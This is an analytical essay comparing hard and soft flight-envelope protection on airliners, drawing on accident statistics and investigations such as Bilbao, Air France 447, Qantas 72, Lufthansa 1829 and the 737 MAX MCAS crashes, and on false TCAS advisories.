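As a Boeing 777 nears one of its soft limits, the crew get visual and spoken warnings and the controls become heavier. A determined pilot can still stall, overbank or overstress the aircraft. The crew can also use a guarded switch on the overhead panel to turn off the flight computers' protections and connect the pilot's controls directly to the control surfaces. Airbus crews have no equivalent single switch.

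Captain Ron Rogers of the Air Line Pilots Association, the main North American pilots' union, compared the two designs in a committee report, *Pilot Authority and Aircraft Protections* (1999). He noted that the 777 gave no warning at 2.5 g, so a pilot could pass the structural limit without knowing it. He also mentioned unpublished research suggesting that increasing resistance works poorly on a small sidestick. If so, Airbus's choice of hard limits may have followed partly from its choice of stick.

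### The argument over the last part of the envelope

Airbus argued that hard limits help most pilots get more performance from the aircraft. A pilot who fears a stall or structural damage pulls back cautiously and may not climb enough to clear a ridge. With a hard limit, the pilot can pull the stick fully back at once. John Lauber, then head of Airbus's safety office in Washington, compared this to anti-skid brakes, which stop a car or aircraft better than most people could by adjusting the brake pressure themselves.

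Rogers supported this argument with an example from 1995, when an American Airlines Boeing 757 with conventional controls hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, as its crew tried to climb away. Few people could hold the best angle of attack perfectly by hand in an emergency, but according to the accident report he quotes, doing so might have put the aircraft 300 feet above the point of impact.

The pilots' association replied that hitting the ground does more damage to an aircraft than an excessive load. Its argument depends on how much height the extra load saves, which can be estimated with the calculation used for the F-16's recoveries. In a 45-degree dive at 350 knots, a steady 2.5 g pull-out uses about 1,930 feet of height, while one at 3.75 g, the lowest load at which the structure may break, uses about 1,100. From a 15-degree dive, the figures are about 240 and 130 feet. Even that smaller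 difference could matter, since Evans put the margin between survival and death in most terrain accidents at about 100 feet.

Rogers thought a lightly loaded aircraft might withstand even more. An A320 weighing 169,750 pounds at take-off has to support 2.5 times that weight, plus the 50% reserve, or about 636,600 pounds. Dividing that by a weight of 130,000 pounds later in the flight gives 4.9 g. But burning fuel does not strengthen the engine mountings or the tail. A senior Airbus engineer told Rogers that no engineering analysis supported the figure, and Rogers accepted that only the basic reserve was certain.

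The load limit also matters only at fairly high speeds, because a wing can't produce 2.5 g until the aircraft is flying at about 1.6 times its stalling speed. On a normal approach, where many terrain accidents happen, the aircraft would reach its angle-of-attack limit long before its load limit, and exceeding that angle would soon cause a stall. The pilots' case is therefore much stronger for recovering from a fast dive than for climbing away from a hill on approach.

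Their broader objection was that designers can't foresee everything. The F-16 entered service with hard limits based on a model that had missed a type of deep stall. Pilots who got into one could not move the controls far enough to recover and had to eject, so engineers later added a manual override. Rogers also worried about protections acting on false sensor data, which has since happened. He pointed to American law, which makes the pilot in command the final authority over the aircraft.

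Rogers proposed keeping the limits and adding an override button on the stick, which in one version would allow another half a g with each press. Lauber replied that the extra half a g could turn an approaching stall into a real one, and that nobody had data on which to base training for such a button. He conceded that the designers had probably not foreseen every circumstance.

The association also arranged what seems to be the only published direct comparison of hard and soft limits. Its pilots flew simulated terrain escapes in an Airbus A330-200 at Toulouse and a Boeing 777-300 at Seattle. Neither aircraft had a clear advantage when the pilots made a set control input, but when they aimed for a particular pull-up, they reached it faster and more consistently in the A330. The 777 allowed faster pitching and higher loads, which shortened the time below the starting height but did not necessarily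 reduce the height lost.

These results favour Airbus's argument and carry extra weight because they came from an organisation that opposed hard limits. Rogers recommended that A320 and A330 crews pull fully back, as Airbus advised, and found that no American airline had been teaching this. The evaluation team still preferred soft limits, in case of situations the designers had not foreseen, but described that preference as subjective. The team flew a planned manoeuvre in working aircraft, so its flights could not test how hard limits would perform in unforeseen situations.

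### Loss-of-control accidents by generation

Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958-2025* (2026) divides jet airliners into four generations. The third, from 1980, has electronic displays and computerised navigation. The fourth, from 1988, adds fly-by-wire controls and envelope protection.

Generation 4 has a 91% lower rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents than generation 3. The 89% reduction that Airbus often quotes is for hull losses, in which the aircraft is destroyed or not worth repairing. In the ten years to 2025, generation 3 had about 0.06 fatal loss-of-control accidents per million flights, and generation 4 had none.

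Chance is unlikely to explain that difference. Generation 4 aircraft made about 21 million flights in 2025 alone. If they made at least 100 million over the decade, the expected number of fatal accidents at generation 3's rate would be six or more, and the probability of none would be at most about one in 400.

But the ten-year window leaves out two important accidents. Air France 447, an A330, stalled and crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. In December 2014, an AirAsia A320 also stalled after losing its protections, and all 162 people aboard died. Neither aircraft had working angle-of-attack protection when it stalled, so the accidents show that an aircraft can lose this protection in flight, not that the protection failed to prevent a stall while it was working.

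Other differences between the generations could account for part of the improvement:

- **Displays.** These explain little, because generation 3 has electronic displays and terrain warnings too.
- **Engines.** Generation 3 includes aircraft from the 1980s but also the 737 MAX, whose engines are as modern as those on a new A320. An engine failure can lead to a loss of control, so better engines may have helped a little.
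- **Training and regulation.** Airbus gives both some of the credit for the general fall in accidents. They improved while generation 4 was growing, which distorts the 91% figure more than the ten-year one, since the 91% compares accident rates over the generations' whole history.
- **Airlines.** IATA's figures for 2025, which InTravelReport (2026) reproduces, show 0.72 accidents of all kinds per million flights for member airlines and 3.09 for others. That gap is slightly wider than the one between the overall fatal accident rates of the two generations, 0.14 and 0.04. If weaker airlines fly more of the older aircraft, generation 3 will look worse than its design deserves.

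Airbus does not adjust for any of these. Runway excursions, in which an aircraft leaves the runway, provide a rough check because envelope protection should do little to prevent them. The rate of fatal excursions fell by 60% between generations 3 and 4. If the same general improvements had also cut loss of control by 60%, the generation 4 rate would be 40% of the generation 3 rate. It is actually 9%, which is about three-quarters lower.

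That estimate understates the benefit of protection if fly-by-wire also helped to prevent some runway excursions, and overstates it if airline quality matters more for loss of control than for runway accidents. Airbus also counts the 737 MAX in generation 3 but does not state how it classified the type's two fatal crashes, in which an automatic system called MCAS acted on false data. If it counted them as loss of control, part of generation 3's poor record comes from automation. Even so, confounding could explain the whole reduction only if it were unusually specific to loss of control.

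The figures don't show that hard limits are safer than soft ones. Airbus aircraft made 79% of Generation 4 flights in 2025, but the category also includes the Boeing 777 and 787, and the analysis doesn't give separate rates for hard and soft limits. With so few fatal accidents, a comparison would probably be inconclusive anyway.

*Airbus A32x vs Boeing 737 Safety Occurrences* (Wild, 2024) compared the two manufacturers' main short-haul aircraft from 2008 to 2019. Among reported occurrences, Airbus had 9% fewer accidents than expected and Boeing had 10% more. However, the mix of accident types did not differ significantly between the two, and the higher number of deaths on Boeings seemed to result from the two MAX crashes. The 737 has conventional controls, not the soft limits of the 777, so the study compares manufacturers and whole aircraft rather than the two kinds of limit.

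### Habsheim, 1988

On 26 June 1988 an Air France A320, only recently in service, flew low over an airfield at Habsheim in eastern France during an air show, with 136 people aboard. It hit the trees beyond the runway, and three passengers died.

The French commission of inquiry found that the crew flew at about 30 feet, lower than the trees ahead, with the engines at idle and the speed falling towards the minimum, and applied full power too late. Alpha floor could not help, because the captain had planned to disable it for the display and it does not work below 100 feet in any case. The captain disputed the findings, saying that the engines had responded slowly and that the aircraft had not raised its nose when he pulled back.

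Only his complaint about the nose concerns hard limits. The aircraft was already close to its greatest usable angle of attack and had hardly any speed left to convert into height. Raising the nose a few more degrees might have lifted the aircraft briefly, but could also have stalled it into the forest. The accident is better evidence of what envelope protection can't do than of harm it caused. A crew who trusted the software to keep them flying still needed thrust, and the engines took several seconds to provide it.

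### Bilbao, 2001, and the redesign

The criticism of Airbus is much stronger in the case of an Iberia A320 that landed at Bilbao, Spain, on 7 February 2001. Strong gusts hit the aircraft just before touchdown. The crew pulled back on their sidesticks to abandon the landing, but the aircraft kept descending and struck the runway hard enough to collapse the nose gear. All 143 people aboard survived, but the aircraft was beyond repair.

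Spain's accident investigators named the angle-of-attack protection as the cause. It had been activated by a combination the designers had not considered: vertical gusts, wind shear and simultaneous stick movements by both pilots. It then prevented the nose from rising for the landing. The sensors were working and the computers did what Airbus had programmed them to do. Rogers had warned about this kind of case two years earlier.

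Airbus changed the software so that the protection would no longer respond to gusts in this way, and kept the hard limit. That was reasonable if the fault lay in how the protection judged an approaching stall. But the crew at Bilbao had no time to switch anything off, and would have needed a soft limit or an instant override.

### The Hudson River, 2009

US Airways flight 1549 lost thrust in both engines after hitting geese over New York on 15 January 2009. Captain Chesley Sullenberger landed the A320 on the Hudson River, and all 155 people aboard survived. Early in the emergency, he had started the auxiliary power unit, a small generator in the tail. According to the NTSB, this kept the aircraft in normal law, so its stall protection remained available.

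In the last 50 feet, Sullenberger pulled the stick fully back. The NTSB found that the protections let him do this without risk of stalling. It also found that other features of the software weakened his command, so the aircraft did not reach the greatest angle of attack that normal law allows. The aircraft was descending at about 12.5 feet per second when it hit the water, more than three times the rate Airbus had assumed for a ditching, and the impact tore open the rear fuselage.

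Sullenberger has argued that the software prevented a slightly gentler landing. The NTSB concluded that the aircraft gave the maximum performance available for its weight and configuration at that moment. Both could be partly right. The protection meant that a very busy pilot did not have to judge how close he was to a stall, but it may have left him with a little less lift at the end. Nobody can tell whether he would have used the extra freedom well, and a stall at 30 feet would have dropped the aircraft onto the river.

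The Bilbao and Hudson accidents also show that full back stick does not always give full performance. The software damps some movements before the aircraft reaches its limit, and a pilot can't easily know by how much.

### Air France 447, 2009

Five months after the Hudson landing, ice crystals blocked the airspeed probes of an Air France A330 cruising over the Atlantic at 35,000 feet. The speed readings no longer matched, so the autopilot disconnected and the controls changed to alternate law, without angle-of-attack protection. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, stalled, and fell into the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected. All 228 people aboard died.

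The BEA, the French investigators, found in its 2012 final report on Air France 447 that the crew never recognised the stall, although the warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The warning then stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the computers rejected the data, and it could start again when the pilot lowered the nose. The BEA thought the pilot might have shared a common belief that the aircraft could not stall.

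In normal law, the same pull on the stick would probably not have stalled the aircraft. The accident therefore supports the case for protections that keep working after more failures, and Airbus's new pitch limit seems designed for this type of mistake. But the accident also suggests that protection can have a drawback when crews rarely practise flying without it. A pilot with soft limits can stall the aircraft on any flight, and so has more reason to remember that risk. Airbus began adding extra protections to alternate law in 2020, but by early 2026 it had not yet fitted the pitch limit to any A330, the type that crashed.

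### China Airlines 006, 1985

The pilots' association often cited a Boeing 747SP that survived loads of about 5 g, twice the normal limit. On 19 February 1985, one of its four engines lost power at 41,000 feet over the Pacific. The autopilot tried to hold the aircraft straight until it could move the controls no further. When the captain disconnected it, the aircraft rolled over and dived to roughly 9,000 feet in two minutes before the crew regained control. They landed at San Francisco. The dive had torn off large parts of the tail.

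The NTSB blamed the captain for concentrating on the engine instead of watching the flight instruments, and found that he had relied too much on the autopilot. Lauber argued that an Airbus would have descended to keep its speed before the situation became an upset. The argument is plausible, although nobody could test it on that flight.

The crew also may not have needed to pull 5 g. They levelled off with about 9,000 feet to spare, so a gentler pull-out might have been possible. A load that damages the tail can also make the aircraft harder to control. The case shows that an airliner can survive far more than its design limit, which supports Rogers's view of the structure's reserve strength. It is weaker evidence that the pilots survived because they were free to use that reserve.

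The FAA recorded Airbus's own research on this question when it certified the A380. Airbus found that pilots rarely, if ever, exceeded the load limit to avoid a collision, and that its other protections would have prevented most or all of the upsets in which pilots had exceeded the limit. No independent body seems to have published a similar review.

### How regulators accepted hard limits

No regulator ordered manufacturers to adopt envelope protection. When the A320 appeared, American and European rules were written for mechanical controls and had no standard for software that could override a pilot's command. The FAA dealt with this through special conditions, which are extra requirements for one aircraft model with an unusual feature. European authorities used a similar procedure.

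The FAA mostly tried to make sure that the limits left pilots enough freedom. Its conditions for the A350 require the software to allow at least 2.5 g with the flaps in and 2 g with them out, and the FAA stated that it had no regulatory or safety reason to prevent the design. The FAA noted that another set of conditions does not "require that the limiter exist". Airbus had to show that its hard limits were acceptable, but not that they were safer than soft ones.

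The FAA also allowed the software to replace some structural margin. Airliners normally need a wide gap between their design cruising and diving speeds, in case of an accidental dive. Airbus asked for a narrower gap on the A380 because its speed protection would intervene. Boeing objected that its own equivalent system on the 777 had to fail less than once in 100,000 flight hours, while the A380's could fail once in 1,000. The FAA answered that the A380 warned its crew of failures and gave them a procedure to follow, so overall safety was about equal. An override of the speed limit, at least, would therefore affect structural safety as well as the pilot's authority, because Airbus designed the airframe partly around the protection.

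Industry bodies went further than the regulators. In February 2003 the Loss of Control Joint Safety Implementation Team, an American group from government and industry, called envelope protection the most effective way to prevent future loss-of-control accidents. In its *Implementation Plan for Flight Envelope Protection in New Airplane Designs* (2003), the team asked for protection against low speed, excessive bank and uneven thrust, "using hard or soft limits". It budgeted only about $70,000, mostly to have a trade association write to manufacturers. Airbus, Boeing, Embraer and Bombardier all agreed to include protection in future designs, according to SKYbrary's *SE040* (2022). The team did not expect a measurable benefit by 2007, because so few aircraft would be new by then. Turboprops had no fly-by-wire protection, so the team asked their manufacturers to provide the same benefits in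 new designs as far as they could.

Certifying each model separately also produced uneven standards. The FAA Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee's *FTHWG Phase 2 Final Recommendation Report* (2017) found that the intended level of safety had been fairly consistent, but the detailed requirements differed between aircraft and between authorities. The committee's working group, which included Airbus, Boeing and the pilots' association, proposed common rules.

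The FAA used that work in its *Special Conditions* (2023) for the A321neo XLR. These require that protections do not "unduly limit the maneuvering capability of the airplane", interfere with emergency manoeuvres or hinder recovery from an abnormal attitude. Protections must also work acceptably in turbulence and not obstruct an escape from wind shear, conditions like those the software handled poorly at Bilbao. The requirements set no fixed numbers. The only response to the FAA's proposal came from the Air Line Pilots Association, which supported it.

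## When automation overrode pilots on false information

Software that corrects or limits a pilot depends on its sensors. On at least four flights between 2008 and 2019, flight-control software pushed an airliner's nose down because of a false angle-of-attack reading, while the pilots tried to raise it. Two of the aircraft landed safely, and the other two, both Boeing 737 MAXs, crashed and killed 346 people. TCAS can also act on false information, but the pilots usually fly the unnecessary manoeuvre themselves.

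### Qantas 72: two bad readings 1.2 seconds apart

On 7 October 2008 a Qantas A330 carrying 315 people from Singapore to Perth was cruising at 37,000 feet. Its nose dropped suddenly, throwing almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), counts at least 119 injured, 12 of them seriously. A second, gentler dive followed less than three minutes later, and the crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia.

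The A330 has three air data units, each of which sends readings from its own sensors to the flight-control computers. Two minutes before the first dive, unit 1 began sending occasional, wildly wrong values without marking them as invalid. It had probably attached the label of one measurement to the value of another. The other two units worked normally.

An obvious defence is to use the middle of the three readings, and for most measurements the computers did. But the second and third angle-of-attack sensors are close together on the right side of the fuselage. If the aircraft slipped sideways, both could be wrong in the same way and outvote a correct reading from the left. Airbus therefore used the average of readings 1 and 2, with some safeguards:

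1. If either reading strayed too far from the middle value of all three, the computers went on using their last good value for 1.2 seconds.
2. If the reading stayed wrong for more than a second, they rejected that unit for the rest of the flight.
3. Otherwise, when the 1.2 seconds ended, they accepted the next pair of readings without the usual check.

A single spike therefore did no harm, but a short spike got through if another was present when the 1.2 seconds ended. Airbus reproduced the first dive in a simulation with a false reading of 50.6 degrees from unit 1 and a true reading of 2.3 degrees from unit 2. Their average is about 26 degrees, far beyond the stalling angle.

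Two functions then moved the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail that raise and lower the nose. Angle-of-attack protection moved them 4 degrees, and a function that counters the A330's tendency to pitch up at high speed and high angle of attack moved them another 6 degrees. For about 1.8 seconds, the captain's pull on the sidestick had no effect. The aircraft lost 690 feet before it began to climb back. In the second dive, his pull had no effect for about 2.8 seconds.

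The crew could not reasonably have prevented the first dive. Stall and overspeed warnings sounded, and fault messages kept appearing, but none suggested a problem with the flight controls. Switching off the air data from unit 1 would have prevented the dive, but no message or procedure called for it. The same unit had failed in the same way in September 2006. The crew on that flight took 30 minutes to switch it off, and no dive occurred. After the accident, Airbus told crews which switches to use. When another Qantas A330 had the fault in December 2008, its pilots switched off the air data after 28 seconds.

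Airbus had created the gap in 1991–92, when it rewrote the calculation after flight tests exposed a different problem. It did not find the gap in its reviews, safety analysis or simulations, partly because nobody had seen an air data unit fail like this. Airbus has since removed the 1.2-second memory and added a check for erratic readings.

The ATSB thought it very unlikely that the fault could have destroyed an aircraft. The false command was close to the largest that the two functions could give, and after two dives the computers' fault detection removed the angle-of-attack protection. Near the ground, the other function would not have been available. In simulations just above 500 feet, the aircraft lost less than 100 feet even if the crew did nothing.

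This was the only such dive in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340. The ATSB put the rate at less than 3.6 per 100 million hours, within the certification limit of one per 10 million for a failure that could seriously injure a few people. However, one event is weak evidence that the limit has been met, because the 95% confidence interval extends to about two per 10 million hours, twice the limit.

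### Lufthansa 1829: two frozen sensors outvote the good one

On 5 November 2014 a Lufthansa A321 with 109 people aboard took off from Bilbao in the rain. About eight minutes later, two of its three angle-of-attack vanes froze at about 4.5 degrees, according to the BFU's *Interim Report* (2015). Nothing happened at first, because that was a safe angle at the aircraft's speed.

But a wing stalls at a smaller angle as the aircraft approaches the speed of sound, so the software lowers the angle at which protection begins (alpha prot) and the greatest angle it allows (alpha max). As the A321 climbed and accelerated, alpha prot fell to 4.2 degrees, below the frozen reading. The co-pilot noticed something odd about the speed display and disconnected the autopilot. The protection activated at once and lowered the nose.

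The co-pilot pulled the stick up to three-quarters of the way back, but the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet per minute. After about 45 seconds the commander took over and pulled it fully back, which levelled the aircraft at 27,000 feet after it had lost nearly 4,000 feet.

With the protection active, releasing the stick commands alpha prot and pulling it fully back commands alpha max. Pulling back worked only because alpha max was still above the frozen reading. If the aircraft had flown fast enough for alpha max to fall below that reading, the software would have kept lowering the nose even with the stick fully back.

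The three-sensor comparison made things worse. The two frozen readings matched, so about a minute after the autopilot disconnected, the computers rejected the third sensor, the only one still working.

To stay level, the commander now had to hold the stick about two-thirds of the way back. The crew found no suitable procedure in their handbook, so they exchanged text messages with the airline's technicians. The technicians first suggested switching off unit 3 if necessary, but that was the working unit, and switching it off changed nothing. They then realised from the angle readings that the other two might be frozen. At 08:59, some 55 minutes after the descent began, the crew switched off unit 2. The controls changed to alternate law, the protection stopped, and the commander no longer had to pull back on the stick.

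Airbus sent airlines an emergency procedure on 8 December, and EASA (2014) made it mandatory the next day. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Airplanes* (2015) reproduces it. If the nose keeps dropping at a speed above the normal minimum and pulling back on the stick can't stop it, the crew must immediately switch off two of the three air data units. They don't have to work out which sensor is wrong, because the software turns the protection off when only one unit is on.

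The procedure also describes unusual movements of the protection markings on the speed display, which can let a crew act before the nose drops. Adding the procedure to the manual cost an American airline an estimated $85 per aircraft, but it relied on pilots recognising a false limit quickly. It included the condition about speed partly because switching off the protection during a real stall would be dangerous.

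The FAA attributed the blockage to water that froze beneath the vanes. The manufacturer examined the sensors with the BFU present and found no defect to explain it. The US Department of Transportation later published a rule that replaced the emergency directive with one requiring airlines to inspect, test and replace certain sensors. EASA (2019) later required airlines to delete the procedure from the manuals of modified aircraft.

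### What MCAS was for

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was an automatic function on the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner with conventional controls. The MAX's engines are larger than those of earlier 737s and sit further forward and higher. At a high angle of attack their casings produce extra lift, which tends to raise the nose. Without MCAS, the control column would therefore have become easier to pull as the aircraft approached a stall, but certification rules require the pull to keep getting heavier. MCAS compensated by turning the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It was active only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted.

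MCAS was meant to make the 737 MAX handle like earlier 737s. Unlike envelope protection, it did not limit what a pilot could command, and a pilot could still stall the aircraft while it was working. The closest Airbus equivalent is the function that supplied 6 of the 10 degrees of elevator movement on Qantas 72, since both compensate for a tendency to pitch up.

Airbus's protections compare three angle-of-attack sensors and run on several computers that check one another. The MAX had two sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on any one flight.

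In the original design, MCAS acted only when both the angle of attack and the load were high, and it could turn the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Flight tests then showed that the aircraft also needed help at low speed, where the load is normal. Boeing removed the load condition and raised the limit to about 2.5 degrees. A false reading from one sensor alone could then trigger a much larger movement.

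### How a limited movement became an unlimited one

If the sensor wrongly reported a high angle, MCAS worked like this:

1. It turned the stabiliser for up to about nine seconds, which lowered the nose.
2. The pilot could stop it and raise the nose again with the electric trim switches on the control column.
3. Five seconds after the pilot released those switches, MCAS acted again if the reading was still high.

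Boeing had limited how far MCAS could trim the nose down in each activation, but not in total. If the pilot only partly reversed each activation, the trim accumulated until even a full pull on the column couldn't hold the nose up. On earlier 737s, pulling hard on the column stopped automatic trim that was working against the pilot. Boeing disabled this safeguard for MCAS because MCAS was meant to act while the pilot was pulling.

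### The pilot as the safety device

Boeing's safety analysis assumed that a crew would recognise a false activation as runaway trim, an existing emergency in which the stabiliser moves by itself. The crew would oppose it with the column and the trim switches, and turn off the electric trim if necessary. The analysis assumed they would respond in about four seconds. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator, and described the result as catastrophic.

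The assumption that pilots would stop MCAS in time mattered because certification rules allow a failure to be more frequent if its effects are less severe. Under that assumption, a false activation would not be catastrophic, so Boeing could justify using one sensor.

A faulty angle-of-attack sensor also caused a stall warning and unreliable speed readings, so the crews faced several alarms at once. Aerospace America reported that Boeing had not tested how pilots would respond to all the alerts together. In September 2019 the NTSB published a review, *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, that asked the FAA to change how it assesses such failures. In a statement about the review, the NTSB identified a gap between the certification assumptions and what those crews experienced.

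Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals and training. It argued that crews would rarely encounter the system and that the runaway-trim procedure already covered a malfunction. Boeing also had a commercial reason to keep the differences between 737 models small. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* identifies "Level B" training, which pilots of earlier 737s could complete without a simulator, as a design objective for the MAX.

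The FAA certified the 737 MAX on the understanding that pilots would notice and overcome a false activation of MCAS. No regulator had knowingly decided that the system should prevail over pilots, and many of the officials responsible did not know how far Boeing had extended the system's authority. Jeffrey Guzzetti, a former head of the FAA's accident investigation division, told the Los Angeles Times that the Indonesian report confirmed that Boeing had failed to ensure a safe design and that the FAA's oversight had been inadequate.

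The MAX therefore differs from the cases in which regulators openly transferred authority to automation. ICAO announced the rule on TCAS, and the FAA published conditions for Airbus's hard limits and invited comments. MCAS took away part of the pilots' control without anyone first asking whether it should.

### Lion Air 610 and Ethiopian Airlines 302

On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX flew from Denpasar to Jakarta with a newly fitted angle-of-attack sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly lowered the nose. With help from a third pilot travelling in the cockpit, the crew turned off the electric trim and used a hand wheel to trim the aircraft for the rest of the flight. Their entry in the aircraft's log was incomplete, according to KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), and maintenance staff did not correct the fault.

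The next morning the same aircraft took off as flight 610. Its captain reversed MCAS more than 20 times with the trim switches, but never turned off the electric trim. He then handed control to the first officer, who made shorter corrections, and the nose-down trim built up. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people aboard.

Indonesia's investigators listed nine contributing factors, according to *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019). They criticised maintenance and the crew's handling of the emergency as well as the design. The crew of the previous flight had stopped MCAS without knowing what it was, but they had an extra person to watch and think, and an approved design should not depend on that.

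After the crash, Boeing and the FAA reminded airlines of the runaway-trim procedure, and Boeing disclosed the existence of MCAS. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX took off from Addis Ababa, and its left sensor failed almost at once. MCAS lowered the nose, and the pilots turned off the electric trim as the procedure required. By then the stabiliser was well out of position and the aircraft was flying very fast, with the engines still at take-off thrust. The forces on the tail made the manual trim wheel too hard to turn. The crew switched the electric trim on again, MCAS lowered the nose again, and the aircraft crashed about six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people aboard.

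The cut-out switches on the MAX were part of the difficulty. On the previous generation of 737s, one of the two switches stopped only the automatic trim and left the pilots their electric trim, but on the MAX either switch disabled both. The Ethiopian crew could therefore stop MCAS only by giving up electric trim, the most effective way to reverse what MCAS had done.

### The MCAS redesign

Regulators grounded the MAX in March 2019, and the FAA cleared it to fly again in November 2020. MCAS now acts only if both sensors agree, it acts only once in response to a false angle of attack, and its movement is always small enough for a pilot to override with the column. Boeing also described the system in its manuals, and the FAA required simulator training.

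With two sensors, the software can detect a disagreement but can't determine which sensor is right, so it switches MCAS off. This is acceptable because the aircraft remains controllable without MCAS, although it is somewhat easier to stall. If both sensors froze at the same wrong angle, as on Lufthansa 1829, comparing them would not reveal the error. The crew would still be protected because MCAS can activate only once and can move the stabilizer only a limited amount.

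### False TCAS advisories

On 1 March 2025, a month after the fatal collision near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, several airliners there received TCAS alerts about aircraft that did not exist. One crew had an alert at about 1,200 feet and reported something "diving straight onto us", according to AirlineGeeks' *Cruz Reveals Cause of False Traffic Alerts*. The FAA found no conflicting traffic. Some pilots took evasive action, according to Flying's *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts*.

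Senator Ted Cruz blamed improper testing of counter-drone equipment by the Secret Service and the Navy. The FAA's acting head confirmed that account at a hearing, according to FlightGlobal. The Secret Service denied testing anything that day. In a letter, House Transportation Committee Democrats cited the FAA's finding that the Secret Service had operated a counter-drone system outside the agreed requirements. The disagreement may be partly about what counts as a test.

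An attacker could also cause false advisories. On 21 January 2025 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2025), warned of two weaknesses in TCAS. According to CISA's *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) II*, one could make nonexistent aircraft appear and trigger unwanted RAs, and the other could stop a TCAS unit from issuing RAs. Researchers had demonstrated both effects on certified equipment, according to the University of Genoa's *Serious vulnerabilities discovered in the anti-collision system of airliners*.

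CISA knew of no attack outside a laboratory and thought one unlikely. Airlines can remove the second weakness, the loss of RAs, by upgrading to ACAS X or fitting a newer transponder. The first weakness, false RAs, is more troubling under the present rules, and CISA listed no remedy for it. An aircraft that loses its RAs still has air traffic control, but a pilot who obeys the rule will leave an assigned altitude for no reason when given a false RA, and with AP/FD TCAS the autopilot may do it.

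Pilots must follow an RA whether or not it is correct. The European rule requires this even when they can't see any traffic, since the other aircraft may be hidden by cloud or approaching from behind.

This is still a sensible rule if false RAs are uncommon. If ignoring a real RA does 100 times as much harm, on average, as following a false one, pilots should follow every RA unless about 99% of them are false. Nobody has measured the actual ratio of harms, and it would be lower close to the ground or in crowded airspace, where an unnecessary manoeuvre is more dangerous. One false RA normally causes a small, brief deviation, but several at once near a busy airport could send many aircraft off their clearances while the rules prevent the controller from redirecting them.

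A single crew can't easily recognise such a situation, but a controller who hears several reports and sees no traffic can. A procedure for the authorities to temporarily suspend the duty in a particular area is therefore a better safeguard than more discretion for each pilot.

### Recognising the fault and regaining control

| | Qantas 72 | Lufthansa 1829 | 737 MAX crashes | False RA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
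| Main clue for the crew | Contradictory warnings | Continuous nose-down movement at a safe speed | Repeated trim movement among other alarms | Usually none |
| Effect of pulling back | None for about 2–3 seconds | Stopped the descent | Too weak once the trim built up | Works normally |
| Remedy | Switch off air data from unit 1 | Switch off air data units | Trim nose up, then turn off electric trim | Stop following the RA |
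| Remedy in the crew's procedures | No | No | Yes, but without explaining MCAS at first | No, unless the RA endangers the aircraft |

The time available mattered as much as the remedy. The Qantas 72 dive was over before anyone could have reached a switch, so only the limit on elevator movement and seat belts could protect the passengers. The Lufthansa crew had almost an hour because pulling back on the stick still worked. The MAX crews had minutes, and each activation they did not fully reverse made the next one harder to overcome.

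When TCAS issues a false resolution advisory (RA), pilots remain in control of the aircraft but have almost no way of knowing that they should disobey it.

### Sensors, limits, disclosure and switches

The case for independent sensors is strong, but having several is not enough. The A330 had two good readings, and its software still used bad data from the third sensor. Voting assumes that sensors fail independently, but on the A321 the same freezing conditions disabled two sensors of the same design. Designers also have to test what happens when the majority is wrong and when the software switches between ways of using the data.

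Errors can also arise in the computers that process sensor data, where more angle-of-attack vanes would not prevent them. EASA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive* (2025) addressed such a fault on the A320 family on 28 November 2025. AVweb's *EASA Issues Emergency Directive On A320 Aircraft* reports that an aircraft had briefly pitched down without a command, and that investigators linked this to corrupted data in a flight-control computer. They suspected intense solar radiation. Scramble's *EASA issues EAD for A320-family* links the directive to a JetBlue flight of 30 October, on which the autopilot corrected the descent within seconds.

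Limits on automation's authority are the best protection against unforeseen faults, because they work whatever the cause. They have to apply to the total effect. The original MCAS limited each movement but could repeat it indefinitely, which made the limit of little use. The A321's protection had a similar weakness, since its nose-down command could continue for as long as the false reading did.

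Telling pilots about the fault made a clear difference on the A330, where the time to switch off the faulty unit fell from 30 minutes to 28 seconds. That compares only two crews, but Airbus had changed little else for the second one. The Ethiopian crash shows that telling pilots is not enough. Its pilots had been told about the fault, but the switches they were told to use left them only the manual trim wheel, which they couldn't turn.

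A usable way to disconnect automation has to stop the faulty function quickly and leave the pilot enough control to recover the aircraft. Neither the A321 nor the 737 MAX provided this. Auto GCAS comes closer, because the pilot can override it during the manoeuvre.

### Why the cases do not give a rate of net harm

Investigators studied these flights, like those at Yaizu and Überlingen, because something went wrong. If a pilot pulls an Airbus sidestick fully back and the aircraft does not stall, the flight may never appear in an accident database. Estimating each system's net harm would require counting the accidents it prevented as well as those it caused, over the same flying hours.

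The count of failures is incomplete. The 2006 fault on the Qantas A330 looked like nuisance messages, so nobody investigated it further. The ATSB found that manufacturers often hear about a faulty unit only if an airline removes it and sends it to them. After the Lufthansa incident, the BFU obtained several analyses of how often angle-of-attack sensors stick, but the analyses used different methods. In March 2015, the BFU was still trying to work out how likely a repeat was.

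The A330's record is too limited to settle whether its protections prevent more harm than they cause. If A330 and A340 flights averaged five hours, the two types' 28 million flight hours would be about 5.6 million flights. Airbus's figure for the previous generation of airliners is about 0.06 fatal loss-of-control accidents per million flights. At that rate, a rough estimate is that the two types would be expected to have about a third of one such accident without their protections. The protections may therefore not have prevented any such accident, and their expected benefit is too small to weigh meaningfully against one dive that seriously injured 12 people.

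The MAX crashes are strong evidence against the original MCAS, which caused two disasters within five months and is not known to have prevented any. But MCAS was not designed to stop pilots from stalling, so the 346 deaths should not be counted against envelope protection.

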